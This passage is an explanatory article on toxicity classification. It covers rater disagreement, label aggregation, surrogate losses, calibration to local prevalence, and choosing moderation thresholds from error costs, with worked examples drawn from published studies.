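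They then checked whose ratings Perspective's scores resemble. For anti-Black posts, the scores had a correlation of 0.29 with the racism ratings of people high in racist beliefs and 0.17 with those of people low in them. This was a pilot, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056), so I wouldn't — 

on this evidence alone — conclude that Perspective has picked up one group's outlook.

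If beliefs and experience matter this much, adjusting a classifier to a demographic group should help only a little. Kumar and colleagues tried this with Perspective, looking for the score threshold that best separated the comments people wanted to see from those they didn't. A single threshold for everybody was right 37% of the time. Separate thresholds for groups, such as age or religious groups, reached 44% at best, and a separate threshold for each person reached 68%. This comparison makes personal thresholds look better than they are. The shared threshold was right less than half the time because the researchers had chosen it to maximise F1, not accuracy. They also seem to have tested each personal threshold on the same 20 comments they had fitted it to. People within a group clearly differ, but the size of the gain from personal thresholds is uncertain.

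### Opinion, error and different readings

Raters sometimes disagree for reasons other than opinion. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) traces disagreements to differences between raters, problems in the text, unclear instructions and randomness. It also separates disagreement that shrinks when raters get more time or information from disagreement that doesn't. Raters who differ because one of them doesn't know a slang word will agree once somebody explains it, but more information probably won't settle whether a joke about religion is acceptable. Some crowd-workers also lie about where they live to qualify for better-paid tasks, and then misunderstand local expressions.

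Schouten and colleagues examined their own raters' disagreements in *ToxiREX*. Three people rated each comment, and their agreement on whether it might be toxic ranged from a kappa of 0.32 in German and Dutch to 0.60 in Turkish. The researchers then took 47 English comments in which all three raters had found a toxic implication, and looked at the more detailed questions. One question was whether the comment attributes a situation, a quality or a behaviour to somebody:

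| Outcome for the three raters | Share of comments |
| --- | --- |
| Same answer | 38% |
| At least one rater had made a mistake | 11% |
| Different answers, all of them correct | 23% |
| Different but defensible readings | 15% |
| A conflict that none of these explains, at least in part | 13% |

Raters can give different answers that are all correct, because a comment can imply several things. One comment about the earthquake in Turkey dealt with both harm to Muslim Turks and President Erdoğan's conduct, and the raters picked different parts of it.

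These figures come from raters who reviewed their own work after seeing each other's answers, which makes it easy to be generous. Everybody also already considered the comments toxic, so the breakdown doesn't tell us how often a split between "toxic" and "not toxic" is a mistake. It is still a good reason not to treat a raw disagreement rate as a measure of how divided people are.

A more common way to reduce error is to remove careless raters. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes a collection of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. In the part the researchers analyse most closely, 123 Americans, recruited for a balance of ages and ethnic groups, each rated all 350 conversations. The researchers discarded 19 of these raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. This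 probably removed a lot of careless ratings, but it could also remove a fast reader who sincerely believes that nothing a chatbot writes is unsafe. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that separating sincere beliefs from noise needs more work.

A safety specialist at the company labelled each of the 350 conversations, and five more experts checked the label. The experts' label differed from the crowd's majority in 34% of conversations. In 30%, the experts judged the conversation unsafe and the crowd judged it safe; the reverse happened in 4%. These experts write the company's rating guidelines, so their labels are prescriptive in Röttger and colleagues' sense, and the crowd was not necessarily wrong in that 30%.

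Experts sometimes disagree with each other too. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) cites research on a popular Reddit forum whose moderators disagreed about 29% of removed posts.

### From several ratings to one target

Suppose ten people say whether each of three comments is toxic. All ten say yes to comment A, six say yes to comment B, and one says yes to comment C. The training targets depend on how the builders combine these answers:

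| Method | Targets for A, B and C | What it discards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote | Toxic, toxic, not toxic | How close the vote was |
| One "yes" is enough | Toxic, toxic, toxic | Whether one rater objected or all of them |
| Soft label | 1.0, 0.6, 0.1 | Who objected |
| Model of each rater | Ten separate answers per comment | Nothing, until someone combines the predictions |

Majority voting works well if a question has a right answer and raters make independent mistakes. If each of five raters is right 80% of the time, their majority is right 94% of the time. It works badly when a minority notices something other people miss. In Kumar and colleagues' study, 16% of the participants were LGBTQ+. Among five raters drawn at random from such a pool, LGBTQ+ raters form a majority only about 3% of the time. If they are the only ones who recognise a comment as an attack, its label will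 almost always be "not toxic".

Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) proposed one remedy, Population-Aligned Instance Replication, which gives ratings from under-represented groups more weight by repeating them in the training data. This corrects the proportions of the pool, but if the target is a majority vote, a group that is a minority in the population will still be outvoted.

The opposite approach is to let a single "yes" decide. Aroyo and colleagues use this rule to combine each rater's answers. Raters in the smaller collection answered 16 detailed safety questions about a conversation, and a "yes" to any of them made the rater's overall verdict "unsafe". The rule catches rare problems, but mistaken answers also accumulate across questions. A rater with a 1% chance of a mistaken "yes" on each question would call 15% of safe conversations unsafe. Kumar and colleagues considered a similar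 rule across raters, taking the highest of the five ratings, but used the median instead because a single outlier often determined the result.

The mean keeps more information than a vote, but it can hide disagreement. On a scale from 0 to 4, five ratings of 2 have the same mean and median as the ratings 0, 0, 2, 4 and 4. The first comment is mildly unpleasant to all five raters, while the second is harmless to some and awful to others. A soft label distinguishes the two comments because it records the share of raters who chose each answer. For a yes-or-no question, the mean and the soft label are the same number.

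Soft labels still don't record who gave each rating. In Goyal and colleagues' data, the comment about the suspect who was "not brown enough" and the one about the black killer had exactly opposite patterns of ratings. If you pool the control raters with the African American raters, both comments get a soft label of 0.5. A classifier trained on these labels learns that the two comments are equally controversial, but it cannot learn that different people object to them.

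Soft labels also need enough raters. If a population is evenly split over a comment, five random raters will be unanimous about 6% of the time. In a pilot by Kumar and colleagues, ten people rated each of 200 comments. Two ratings were enough to come within 10% of the ten-person average for only 37% of the comments, while five were enough for 78%. The researchers chose five as a compromise between accuracy and cost.

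### How well a perfect classifier would do

Even if a classifier perfectly predicts what share of raters would call each comment toxic, a website still has to decide whether to leave comment B up or take it down, and some people will disagree either way.

A classifier that always matches the majority calls A and B toxic and C not toxic, so its accuracy against the majority labels is 100%. It agrees with all ten raters on A, six on B and nine on C, so it matches 25 of the 30 individual ratings, or 83%. No other set of yes-or-no decisions would match more of them, because this one already sides with the larger group every time.

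Gordon and colleagues apply this idea to real datasets after trying to remove ratings that don't reflect what a rater usually thinks. They define a rater's *primary label* for a comment as the answer the rater would give most often if they rated it repeatedly without remembering earlier answers. The *flip probability* is the chance that any one answer differs from the primary label. Their method, the *disagreement deconvolution*, estimates this probability, corrects the ratings for it, and compares the classifier with the corrected ratings.

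The estimate comes from people who rated the same comment twice. If the flip probability is p, the two answers differ when exactly one of them is a flip. The rate of self-contradiction, r, is therefore

r = 2p(1 − p), which gives p = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

Jigsaw's Civil Comments data contain 100,696 such repeated ratings. People are less consistent when they rate divisive comments, so Gordon and colleagues calculate p separately for comments with different levels of agreement. Raters contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time on comments that 55% to 60% of raters had called toxic, which gives a p of 0.176.

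Next comes the correction. Let s be the observed share of "toxic" ratings and q the share of raters whose primary label is "toxic". The observed ratings include the unflipped answers of the first group and the flipped answers of everybody else:

s = q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p, which gives q = (s − p) / (1 − 2p)

For comment B, s is 0.6 and q is about 0.65. The 60 to 40 split becomes 65 to 35, because flips make opinion look more evenly divided than it is. In their worked example, the researchers set aside 18% of the ratings and divide the rest 54 to 28, nearly the same ratio. If the minority's share is smaller than the flip probability, the method treats the whole minority as error.

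Finally, the method draws ten primary labels for each comment according to the corrected shares and checks the classifier's prediction against each of them. The best published model for this task had a ROC AUC of 0.95 on the usual test. A perfect predictor of the majority label has an AUC of 1.0 on that test, but only 0.73 after the deconvolution. The AUC of a real model that the researchers trained fell from 0.973 to 0.726. Scores fell much less on tasks with less room for opinion. The perfect predictor still had an accuracy of 99.7% at picking the right sense of an ambiguous word, and 91.1% at recognising objects in images.

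The fall is so large because the perfect predictor has a recall of only 0.49, although its precision is 0.77. This means that about half of the primary "toxic" labels belong to comments that most raters consider fine. Mild comments are so numerous that occasional objections to them add up to as many as the clearly toxic comments receive.

These figures are upper limits for accuracy but not for ROC AUC, although Gordon and colleagues describe them as the highest that any classifier could achieve. Their perfect predictor answers only yes or no, and a finer ranking can raise the AUC. Measured against the 30 individual ratings of A, B and C, the answers "yes, yes, no" have an AUC of 0.82, while scores of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.1 have an AUC of 0.91. So 0.73 measures how well yes-or-no answers match individual raters' judgments, and a classifier that gives graded scores could exceed it.

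The correction is only partly successful. Gordon and colleagues tested it on 577 comments that some people had rated at least three times, using each person's most frequent answer as their true primary label. The deconvolution brought accuracy 27% closer to its true value and AUC 36% closer. It also removes only inconsistency, so if someone misreads the same sarcastic comment the same way every time, the method treats the misreading as their opinion.

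### Predicting individual raters

Builders can also wait to combine the ratings. In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2022) trained a network with one shared part that reads the text and a separate output for each rater. Other methods, borrowed from film recommendation systems, find raters with similar habits and use some raters' answers to fill in those that others left out.

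A simpler approach is to train one model per group. Goyal and colleagues trained a model on each pool's ratings, using the share of raters who called a comment toxic as the target. On HateCheck, a set of test cases for hate speech, the LGBTQ pool's model had a ROC AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.75 for the control pool's model and 0.66 for Perspective. On test data from Civil Comments, the order reversed, with 0.87 for the LGBTQ pool's model, 0.90 for the control pool's and 0.97 for Perspective. The labels in Civil Comments come from general crowd-workers, so a model that accurately learned a different group's judgments would score lower on this test.

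*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) lets a website operator choose whose ratings a classifier follows. The researchers trained a model on Kumar and colleagues' ratings to predict how each participant would rate a new comment. The operator specifies a jury of, say, twelve people, including six women and four Black people. The program draws participants who fit the description, predicts each one's rating and combines the predictions into a verdict. It repeats this with other draws so that the result doesn't depend on twelve particular people. The juries that moderators and other practitioners put together changed 14% of the classifications.

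The main advantage of a jury is that somebody has to decide openly whose views count. With an ordinary majority vote, that depends on who signed up for the task. One weakness is that jury seats go to people by demographic traits, while Sap and colleagues' results suggest that beliefs matter more. Another is that the jurors' votes are a model's predictions, so a minority seat adds little if the model predicts the majority's opinion for that juror.

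*Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this is a real risk. The researchers ran 15 algorithms that predict individual ratings on 46 English datasets, covering subjects such as hate speech, politeness and emotion. For each rater, they calculated how often other people had given the same text a different rating. The more a rater disagreed with others, the worse the algorithms predicted that rater's ratings. For each additional standard deviation of disagreement, the squared error rose by 2.5% of the squared range of the rating scale. When both ratings and predictions are yes-or-no, that is 2.5 more mistakes per 100 ratings. The result held when the researchers left out any one family of algorithms.

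The number of ratings a person had contributed made no significant difference to how well the algorithms predicted that person's ratings, so collecting more data about a dissenter may not solve the problem. This finding is a correlation across existing raters, and Lowmanstone and colleagues did not test what happens when the same person supplies more ratings.

Another, less worrying explanation is that some raters were careless. A rater who clicks at random disagrees with everyone, and no algorithm could predict their answers. The study relies on the datasets' creators having screened out such raters, so it can't show how much of the extra error comes from carelessness and how much from real dissent. Asking the most unusual raters to rate some texts again would help separate the two. If they repeat their answers and the algorithms still get them wrong, the algorithms are at fault.

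### Language models as raters

Language models can rate far more text than a team of people can. Schouten and colleagues used GPT-4o to label their training data but kept human raters for the test data. This is sensible because mistakes in the training labels then show up in the test results. They also note that language models tend to label too much text as toxic. This did little damage to the choice of which discussions to study, because people checked the selected sample afterwards. But the same errors in training data would teach a classifier to label too much text as toxic.

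A smaller model trained on GPT-4o's labels kept much of GPT-4o's performance with a fraction of the computation. Such a model will tend to repeat GPT-4o's errors as well.

Using a language model in place of a whole pool of raters is harder. If you ask one model about a comment ten times and it answers "toxic" seven times, you have measured that model's consistency, or in Gordon and colleagues' terms, estimated its flip probability. You still don't know whether seven out of ten people would object. Asking the model to answer as a particular person is closer to what jury learning needs. Lowmanstone and colleagues tried predicting individual ratings with language models in preliminary experiments, but dropped them because they cost too much and did no better than existing methods. They also cite Bavaresco and colleagues (2025), who compared language models with human judges on 20 language tasks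 and found that performance varied greatly across them.

Newer models may well do better, but a builder can test this on their own task with a few hundred comments, each rated by ten or more people, including some from the groups the comments attack. If the language model's labels match the majority rating but don't identify the comments these raters disagree on, the model can replace a majority vote but little else.

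## What the loss function rewards and where to set the threshold

Once every comment has a training target, the builders of a classifier still have to choose a loss function, which determines what the scores estimate, and a threshold above which a score leads to action.

### Why training doesn't count mistakes

A website operator wants few mistakes, so the obvious loss is the number of mistakes. This *0–1 loss* is 1 for each comment on the wrong side of the threshold and 0 for every other comment, but training can't use it. A neural network contains millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. At each step, the training program calculates the *gradient*, which shows whether a tiny increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

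If raters called a comment toxic and the model scores it 0.30, a threshold of 0.5 produces one mistake. A small change in the weights that lifts the score to 0.31 improves the model, but there is still one mistake. The count stays the same until the score crosses 0.5, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and the program can't use it to adjust the weights. Cross-entropy, which for this comment is −log(score) with natural logarithms, does change, falling from 1.20 to 1.17.

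Minimising the number of mistakes without a gradient is computationally intractable for many kinds of model, as Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe point out in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (2006). Builders therefore minimise a *surrogate loss*, a substitute that is easier to optimise. The usual surrogates are convex, or bowl-shaped, so a simple linear model can't get stuck in a false minimum. A neural network can, but the surrogate still gives it a usable gradient.

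A surrogate loss can be lower for the model that makes more mistakes. For example, suppose three comments are all labelled toxic. Model X scores each of them 0.55 and makes no mistakes at a threshold of 0.5. Model Y scores them 0.99, 0.99 and 0.40 and makes one. The average cross-entropy is 0.60 for X and 0.31 for Y, so minimising it would select Y.

### What the theory guarantees

Bartlett and colleagues worked out when this kind of conflict disappears. Let q be the probability that a comment's label is "toxic". To make the fewest mistakes, a classifier should call the comment toxic if q is above one half. A surrogate is *classification-calibrated* if, for every q other than one half, the lowest average loss among scores that lead to the wrong call is strictly higher than the lowest among all scores. Bartlett and colleagues proved that this condition is both necessary and sufficient for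 a guarantee that, for every distribution of comments and labels, bringing the surrogate loss down to its minimum also minimizes the number of mistakes.

The test for a convex surrogate is whether its loss, plotted against the *margin*, has a single, downward slope at a margin of zero. The margin is positive when the model's output is on the correct side and negative when it is on the wrong side. Cross-entropy passes this test. One of the paper's counterexamples fails because its curve, although it falls everywhere, has a kink at zero. With that loss, the best output for any comment with a q between a third and two thirds lies exactly on the boundary, so even a perfectly trained model couldn't tell a comment that 40% of raters call toxic from one that 60% do.

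The theorem also limits how many mistakes an imperfectly trained model can make:

ψ(mistakes above the minimum) ≤ surrogate loss above its minimum

Here ψ is an increasing function that depends on the surrogate. For cross-entropy the limit is rather loose. A loss only 0.02 above the minimum allows an error rate 20 percentage points above the best possible. This happens if every comment has a 60% chance of being labeled "toxic" and the model scores them all just below 0.5. The model then gets 60% wrong instead of 40%, although its scores are only about 0.1 too low. Bartlett and colleagues prove tighter limits for data in which few comments are close to an even split, but toxicity datasets often contain many such comments.

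Bartlett and colleagues list three sources of error: limited data, a limited range of models, and the surrogate itself. To isolate the third, they assume in this part of their analysis that data is unlimited and the model can represent any function. Neither is true in practice, and with limited data, the lowest average loss can come from relying on a misleading cue. *Soft-Label Integration for Robust Toxicity Classification* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a chatbot answer that a classifier labels harmless because it contains "I must remind you that".

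The theorem also takes the labels as given, including any that are wrong, and weights false positives and false negatives equally, which few websites would want.

### What cross-entropy estimates

Suppose that a share q of the raters call a comment toxic, and the builders use q as a soft label. If the model's score is p, the cross-entropy is

L(p) = −[q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)]

To find the best score, differentiate with respect to p:

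L′(p) = −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p) = (p − q) / (p(1 − p))

The denominator is positive for any p between 0 and 1, so the slope is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it. The loss is therefore smallest at p = q. For a comment that six of ten raters call toxic, the loss is 0.67 at a score of 0.6, 0.69 at a noncommittal 0.5 and 0.98 at an overconfident 0.9.

So the ideal score is the share of raters who label a comment toxic. It doesn't measure severity, because nothing in the formula depends on how badly the comment hurts anyone.

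The hinge loss, a surrogate used to train support vector machines, is also classification-calibrated, but it doesn't give a share. Its best output is +1 for any q above one half and −1 for any q below it, so a comment with a q of 0.51 gets the same output as one with a q of 0.99. This is fine if the threshold will always be one half, but an operator who may want a different threshold later needs a loss like cross-entropy.

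A model also has to give the same score to comments it can't tell apart, and the best score for them is their average q. A score of 0.5 can therefore mean that half the raters object to each of these comments, or that all raters object to half of the comments and none object to the rest. More information, such as the rest of the thread, would help in the second case but not necessarily in the first.

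*A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection* (Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz, 2024) describes a network with a second output, trained to predict how much raters will disagree about a comment. Moderators choose how much predicted disagreement should send a comment to a person. The framework also uses conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible labels guaranteed to contain the true label, on average, at least a chosen percentage of the time, such as 90%. If the set contains both "toxic" and "not toxic", the prediction is inconclusive. The guarantee holds only if new comments resemble the ones used to set it up. Learning to predict disagreement also takes more raters than most datasets have; the paper cites advice to use at least 12 to 15 per text.

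### Two comments and eleven units of harm

Suppose ten raters judge two comments. Comment A is "Shut up, you clown." Eight raters call it toxic, and its target is annoyed for a minute. Comment B is "Lovely garden. I'll drop by when your husband's away." Seven raters take it for a neighbourly remark and three recognise a threat, but the woman it addresses stops sleeping properly. We assign 1 unit of harm to A and 10 to B. These values are invented, but it is hard to dispute that B does more harm.

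A perfectly trained classifier scores A 0.8 and B 0.3. With a threshold of 0.5, the site removes A and leaves up B, which accounts for 10 of the 11 units of harm. The usual measures don't reveal this problem, because the cross-entropy is as low as it can be and both decisions match the majority of raters.

A lower threshold helps only partly. At 0.25 the site removes both comments, but it also removes every other comment that three raters in ten dislike, most of which aren't threats. No threshold removes B while leaving A up, and a moderator who goes by score and has time for only one of them will always review A.

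Perspective has a separate score for severe toxicity. According to Rieder and Skop, it comes from the same ratings as the main score but is meant to detect what raters call "very toxic". This score is closer to measuring severity, but B still scores low if the seven raters who noticed nothing outvote the three who did.

### Weighting the loss by severity

The natural remedy is to give severe comments more weight in training, but the effect depends on which part of the loss is weighted. If the builders multiply B's whole loss by 10, B's ideal score stays at 0.3, because multiplying the loss curve by a constant doesn't move its lowest point. A model that can't fit every comment will bring its scores for comments like B closer to 0.3, at the expense of its fit to others.

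To change the ideal score, the builders have to apply the weight only to the "toxic" answers. If s is the severity of the comment, the loss becomes

−[s q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)]

and is smallest at

p = s q / (s q + 1 − q)

A, with a severity of 1, stays at 0.8. B, with a severity of 10, rises from 0.3 to 3/3.7, or 0.81, so it now ranks just above A and the 0.5 threshold removes both. But the score is no longer a share of raters, and anyone who reads B's 0.81 as "81% of people would object" will be badly wrong.

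Builders can also keep the share and estimate severity separately. Multiplying the two gives 0.8 for A and 3 for B, which puts B far ahead. Elkan (2001), in *How to deal with the case when one class is rare*, summarises work with Zadrozny on problems like this, where the cost of a mistake differs from case to case. If neither the costs nor the probabilities are known for new cases, builders have to learn to estimate both.

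*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment. Approving a fraudulent payment costs the amount of the payment, which the bank can see before it decides. A website can't see how much harm a comment will do, so it needs new data, at least a severity judgement for each training comment. Ratings on a graded scale are the cheapest data to collect, but reports from the people the comments target would be better, because a stranger's guess at severity is another proxy for harm.

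Weighting can also let a small number of comments dominate the training. If 1% of comments have a weight of 100 and the rest have a weight of 1, that 1% carries about half of the total weight, so a few careless severity ratings can badly distort the model. Nor can weighting correct the score of a comment whose harm every rater missed. If q is 0, then s q is 0 for any severity s, so the man's question to a stranger about her Tuesday walk past the park still has an ideal score of 0.

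### The threshold follows from the costs

Now suppose that the score p really is the probability that a comment is toxic. If the site removes the comment, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × cost_FP, where cost_FP is the cost of a false positive. If the site leaves the comment up, the expected cost is p × cost_FN, where cost_FN is the cost of a false negative. Removing is the better choice when

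(1 − p) × cost_FP ≤ p × cost_FN

which rearranges to

p ≥ cost_FP / (cost_FP + cost_FN)

The right-hand side is the threshold. It depends only on how bad the two mistakes are relative to each other, so an operator only has to decide how many missed toxic comments are as bad as one wrongful deletion. If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. A site that deletes everything above 0.8 is acting as if one wrongful deletion were as bad as four missed toxic comments.

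The formula also works when p is a share of readers. Then cost_FN is the harm to each reader who finds the comment toxic, and cost_FP is the harm to each reader who doesn't find it toxic and would have liked to read it.

So far, correct decisions have carried no loss. Elkan gives a general version that counts only the loss a mistake adds beyond that of the correct decision. The difference matters when flagged comments go to a moderator, because even a correct flag takes staff time. Suppose a review has a loss of 1, a missed toxic comment has a loss of 20, and the moderator always decides correctly. Flagging a harmless comment then adds a loss of 1, and missing a toxic one adds 19, since reviewing it would have had a loss of 1 anyway. The threshold is 1/(1 + 19), or 0.05. When the probability that a comment is toxic is at least 5%, the expected loss from leaving it unflagged is at least 0.05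 × 20 = 1, the loss from a review.

Such costs are easy to get wrong when they are measured from different baselines. Elkan found this mistake in a well-known dataset of German loan applications. Its cost table lists a cost to the bank of 1 for refusing a good customer and 0 for refusing a bad one. But a refusal leaves the bank with the same amount of money either way, so the two entries should be equal. A moderation team would make a similar mistake if it counted the time spent on false alarms but not the time spent on real attacks.

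The right threshold depends on what happens to a comment that scores above it, even if the scores and the site stay the same. According to Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*, a writer who gets a warning from the Perspective plug-in can revise the comment. If it still scores above 0.8, the software holds it until a moderator decides. A false positive here delays the comment and takes a minute of a moderator's time, so 0.8 looks high unless moderators are very scarce.

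Some of Jigsaw's advice reflects a shortage of moderators. A copy of its developer documentation on modsys suggests that a platform with few moderators could hold only comments scored 0.9 or higher, and that a large publisher that reviews everything could spend extra time on those between 0.3 and 0.7, where the model is uncertain. A team that can review only 200 comments a day can take the 200 with the highest scores. It doesn't need a formula to set the threshold, and only the ranking has to be right.

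### Weighting or moving the threshold

Weighting by severity and lowering the threshold lead to the same decision. If a missed toxic comment is s times as harmful as a wrongful removal, the formula gives a threshold of 1/(1 + s). For B, that is 1/11, or 0.09, and its unweighted score of 0.3 is well above it. Elkan proved a version of this for whole datasets, showing that if the number of non-toxic training examples, or their weight, is multiplied by cost_FP/cost_FN, a threshold of 0.5 leads to the same decisions as the cost-based threshold did on the original data.

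The equivalence holds for true probabilities, but researchers disagree about what to do with real models. Elkan recommends training on the data as they are and then applying the cost-based threshold, because rebalancing had little effect on the Bayesian classifiers and decision trees examined in the paper. *Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning* recommends weighting. It shows that, given enough data, an unweighted model with a moved threshold is the best solution only if the model can represent the true probabilities. Otherwise, the best model depends on the cost ratio. A limited model must be inaccurate somewhere, and unweighted training doesn't depend on where the threshold will be. If the threshold is 0.05, estimating a comment's probability as 0.03 instead of 0.08 changes the decision, while estimating it as 0.6 instead of 0.8 doesn't.

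For a service like Perspective, whose customers differ in how much harm they suffer from false positives and missed toxic comments, unweighted training is the only practical choice. A single forum with a small model and a settled policy should also try weighted training, and keep whichever version's errors do less total harm on held-out comments.

### Rare toxicity and calibrated scores

If 1% of comments are toxic, a classifier that always answers "not toxic" is 99% accurate. Some learning methods produce nearly this classifier. Elkan mentions a standard decision-tree program that, when the other classes are rare, often prunes its tree until it always predicts the common class.

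Cross-entropy has no such bias in principle, since its ideal score is still q however rare toxicity is. Builders still make up for the shortage of attacks by collecting extra toxic comments, as Wulczyn and colleagues did, duplicating toxic examples or discarding harmless ones. All of these methods raise the scores, because the scores reflect how common attacks were in the training data.

A score has good *calibration* if, among texts scored 0.7, about 70% have the label "toxic". The threshold formula depends on good calibration. A model that gives every comment a score of 0.05 is perfectly calibrated on a site where 5% of comments are labelled toxic, but it is useless because it doesn't distinguish those comments from the rest. Conversely, Elkan notes that naive Bayes classifiers, a simple older type, often rank cases correctly but tend to give probabilities too close to 0 or 1. ROC AUC measures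 only the ranking, so a high AUC is no evidence of good calibration.

### What a score of 0.9 means at 5% prevalence

According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw normalises Perspective's scores on a dataset that is half toxic and half non-toxic. Few real comment sections are close to evenly split.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 toxic and 1,000 harmless comments, and 100 of them score about 0.9. If the scores are calibrated on this set, 90 of those 100 are toxic and 10 are harmless. On a site where 5% of comments are toxic, there are 19,000 harmless comments for every 1,000 toxic ones. With 19 times as many harmless comments, the number of harmless comments scoring about 0.9 rises from 10 to 190, while the number of toxic ones stays at 90. So 32% of the 280 comments with that score are toxic.

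In general, if b is the share of toxic comments on the site,

corrected probability = score × b / (score × b + (1 − score) × (1 − b))

| Score on the half-toxic set | 1% toxic | 5% toxic | 20% toxic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| 0.7 | 2% | 11% | 37% |
| 0.8 | 4% | 17% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 8% | 32% | 69% |
| 0.95 | 16% | 50% | 83% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 84% | 96% |

An operator who considers both mistakes equally bad wants to act when the corrected probability reaches 50%. That means a threshold of 0.8 on the site with the most toxicity and 0.99 on the site with the least.

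The formula is a special case of a theorem by Elkan that covers any change in the share of positive cases. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) addresses the same problem and mentions case-control studies, in which medical researchers recruit far more sick people than a random sample would contain.

The correction depends on four conditions. The scores must be calibrated on the half-toxic test set. The operator must know b, which requires having people label a random sample of the site's comments. The labels must mean the same thing on the site as in the test set. The site and the test set must differ only in their share of toxic comments, so that the site's toxic comments resemble the toxic ones in the test set, and its harmless comments resemble the harmless ones.

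The last assumption will often fail. On a football forum, plenty of harmless comments contain swearing. If harmless comments there reach 0.9 twice as often as those in the test set, 380 of them will do so, along with the 90 toxic ones, and only 19% of the comments reaching 0.9 will be toxic, instead of 32%. The correction helps show how far off a raw score could be, but labelled comments from the site itself are better.

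This also makes Jigsaw's own reading of the score doubtful. According to the documentation on modsys, a score of 0.9 means that nine out of ten people would consider the comment toxic. Normalising scores on a set where half the comments are toxic doesn't support that reading for an ordinary comment section.

### Why 0.7 doesn't transfer

Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, checked Perspective's calibration on tweets addressed to candidates in the 2017 British general election. They drew 1,000 tweets from a set of 8.93 million, taking 50 from each 0.05 interval of the Perspective score. Five trained raters labelled each tweet using Jigsaw's definition of toxicity.

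The average score in such a sample is about 0.5, so if the scores were calibrated, around 500 of the tweets should have been toxic. Each rater found between 12 and 103. With the majority vote as the label, a tweet scored 0.7 had only about a 0.2 probability of being toxic. The prevalence correction would give the same result if about a tenth of all the tweets were toxic, though the study can't show that prevalence explains the whole gap.

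Vidgen and colleagues then fitted a curve that converts each raw score into the probability they had observed. To test it, they fitted the curve to 80% of the labelled tweets and applied it to the rest. They measured the error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a toxic tweet, 0 for any other), so lower is better. The raw scores had a Brier score of 0.25, the same as predicting 0.5 for every tweet. Recalibration reduced it to 0.06.

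Part of that improvement is easy to get. If a tenth of the tweets were toxic, predicting 0.1 for every tweet would bring the Brier score down to 0.09. Recalibration also doesn't improve the ranking, since the recalibration curve only rises, but Perspective's ranking was already decent, with an AUC of 0.899. A second classifier, for hate speech, had an AUC of 0.745. Its recalibrated probability never exceeded 0.4, so an operator who considers wrongly removing a tweet as bad as wrongly leaving one up should never remove a tweet based on its score alone.

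The choice of threshold also affected the research findings. Ivan Lewis, one of the candidates, received 3,700 tweets, of which ten scored above 0.7 and two above 0.8. Using the lower threshold makes the measured amount of abuse five times as large, and the choice also changes when in the campaign the abuse appears to occur. Vidgen and colleagues prefer to add up the recalibrated probabilities, so 50 tweets that each have a probability of 0.2 count as ten toxic tweets in total. Adding up raw scores would greatly exaggerate the amount of abuse.

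Language can also shift the scores. In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023) scored German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, then machine-translated them into English and scored them again. The median score was 0.132 in German and 0.012 in English. On average, a moderation system would have acted on four times as many tweets in German. The scores of Italian tweets hardly changed after translation, so the gap is probably not mainly due to machine translation softening insults. The prevalence correction can't fix such a gap, because the share of toxic tweets is the same in both versions.

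Nogara and colleagues report that researchers usually choose thresholds between 0.5 and 0.7, and Hartmann and colleagues found that many papers don't report their threshold at all. On GitHub, a user of Detoxify, an open classifier trained on Jigsaw's public data, asked whether 0.7 was a sensible choice. The answer was that 0.7 was a good starting point, but that the threshold would vary with the use and with the tolerance for each kind of error. That is right, but users still have to check the threshold on local data, and too often they have adopted 0.7 without doing so.

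### Choosing a loss and a threshold

The following procedure uses the recalibration steps of Vidgen and colleagues and adds the costs.

1. Write down what will happen to a comment above the threshold, and what each of the four outcomes costs, including the correct ones. Do this separately for warnings, reviews and deletions.
2. Choose a loss that estimates what the decision depends on. If it depends on how many people object, use cross-entropy with the share of raters as the target. If some comments do far more harm than others, collect severity ratings, and either weight the "toxic" answers or train a second model to estimate severity.
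3. Train the model, and record any change to the natural mix of toxic and harmless comments.
4. Score a large number of comments from the site where the classifier will work. Draw a sample spread evenly over the scores, and have several people label it with the original rating question. Vidgen and colleagues found that the benefit of more labels was already tailing off by 1,000.
5. Fit a rising curve from scores to observed probabilities. Calculate the threshold from the costs, and use the curve to find the raw score that corresponds to it.
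6. Apply the threshold to a fresh random sample, multiply each kind of mistake by its cost, and compare the total with the totals for other thresholds and for doing nothing. Include low-scoring comments, because the missed attacks are among them.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 for each language and community, and whenever the model or the discussion changes.

Moderators can check the threshold in daily use by reviewing comments that score just above it. The share of these that are toxic should be close to the probability at which deleting and keeping a comment do equal expected harm. If a wrongful deletion is four times as bad as a miss, that share should be about 80%. If moderators find only 30%, the threshold is too low, and if they find 98%, it is too high. The toxic share among all flagged comments is less useful, because obvious cases with high scores can keep it high even when many deletions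 near the threshold are wrong. Labelling a hundred comments just above the threshold is enough to estimate their toxic share to within about ten percentage points.

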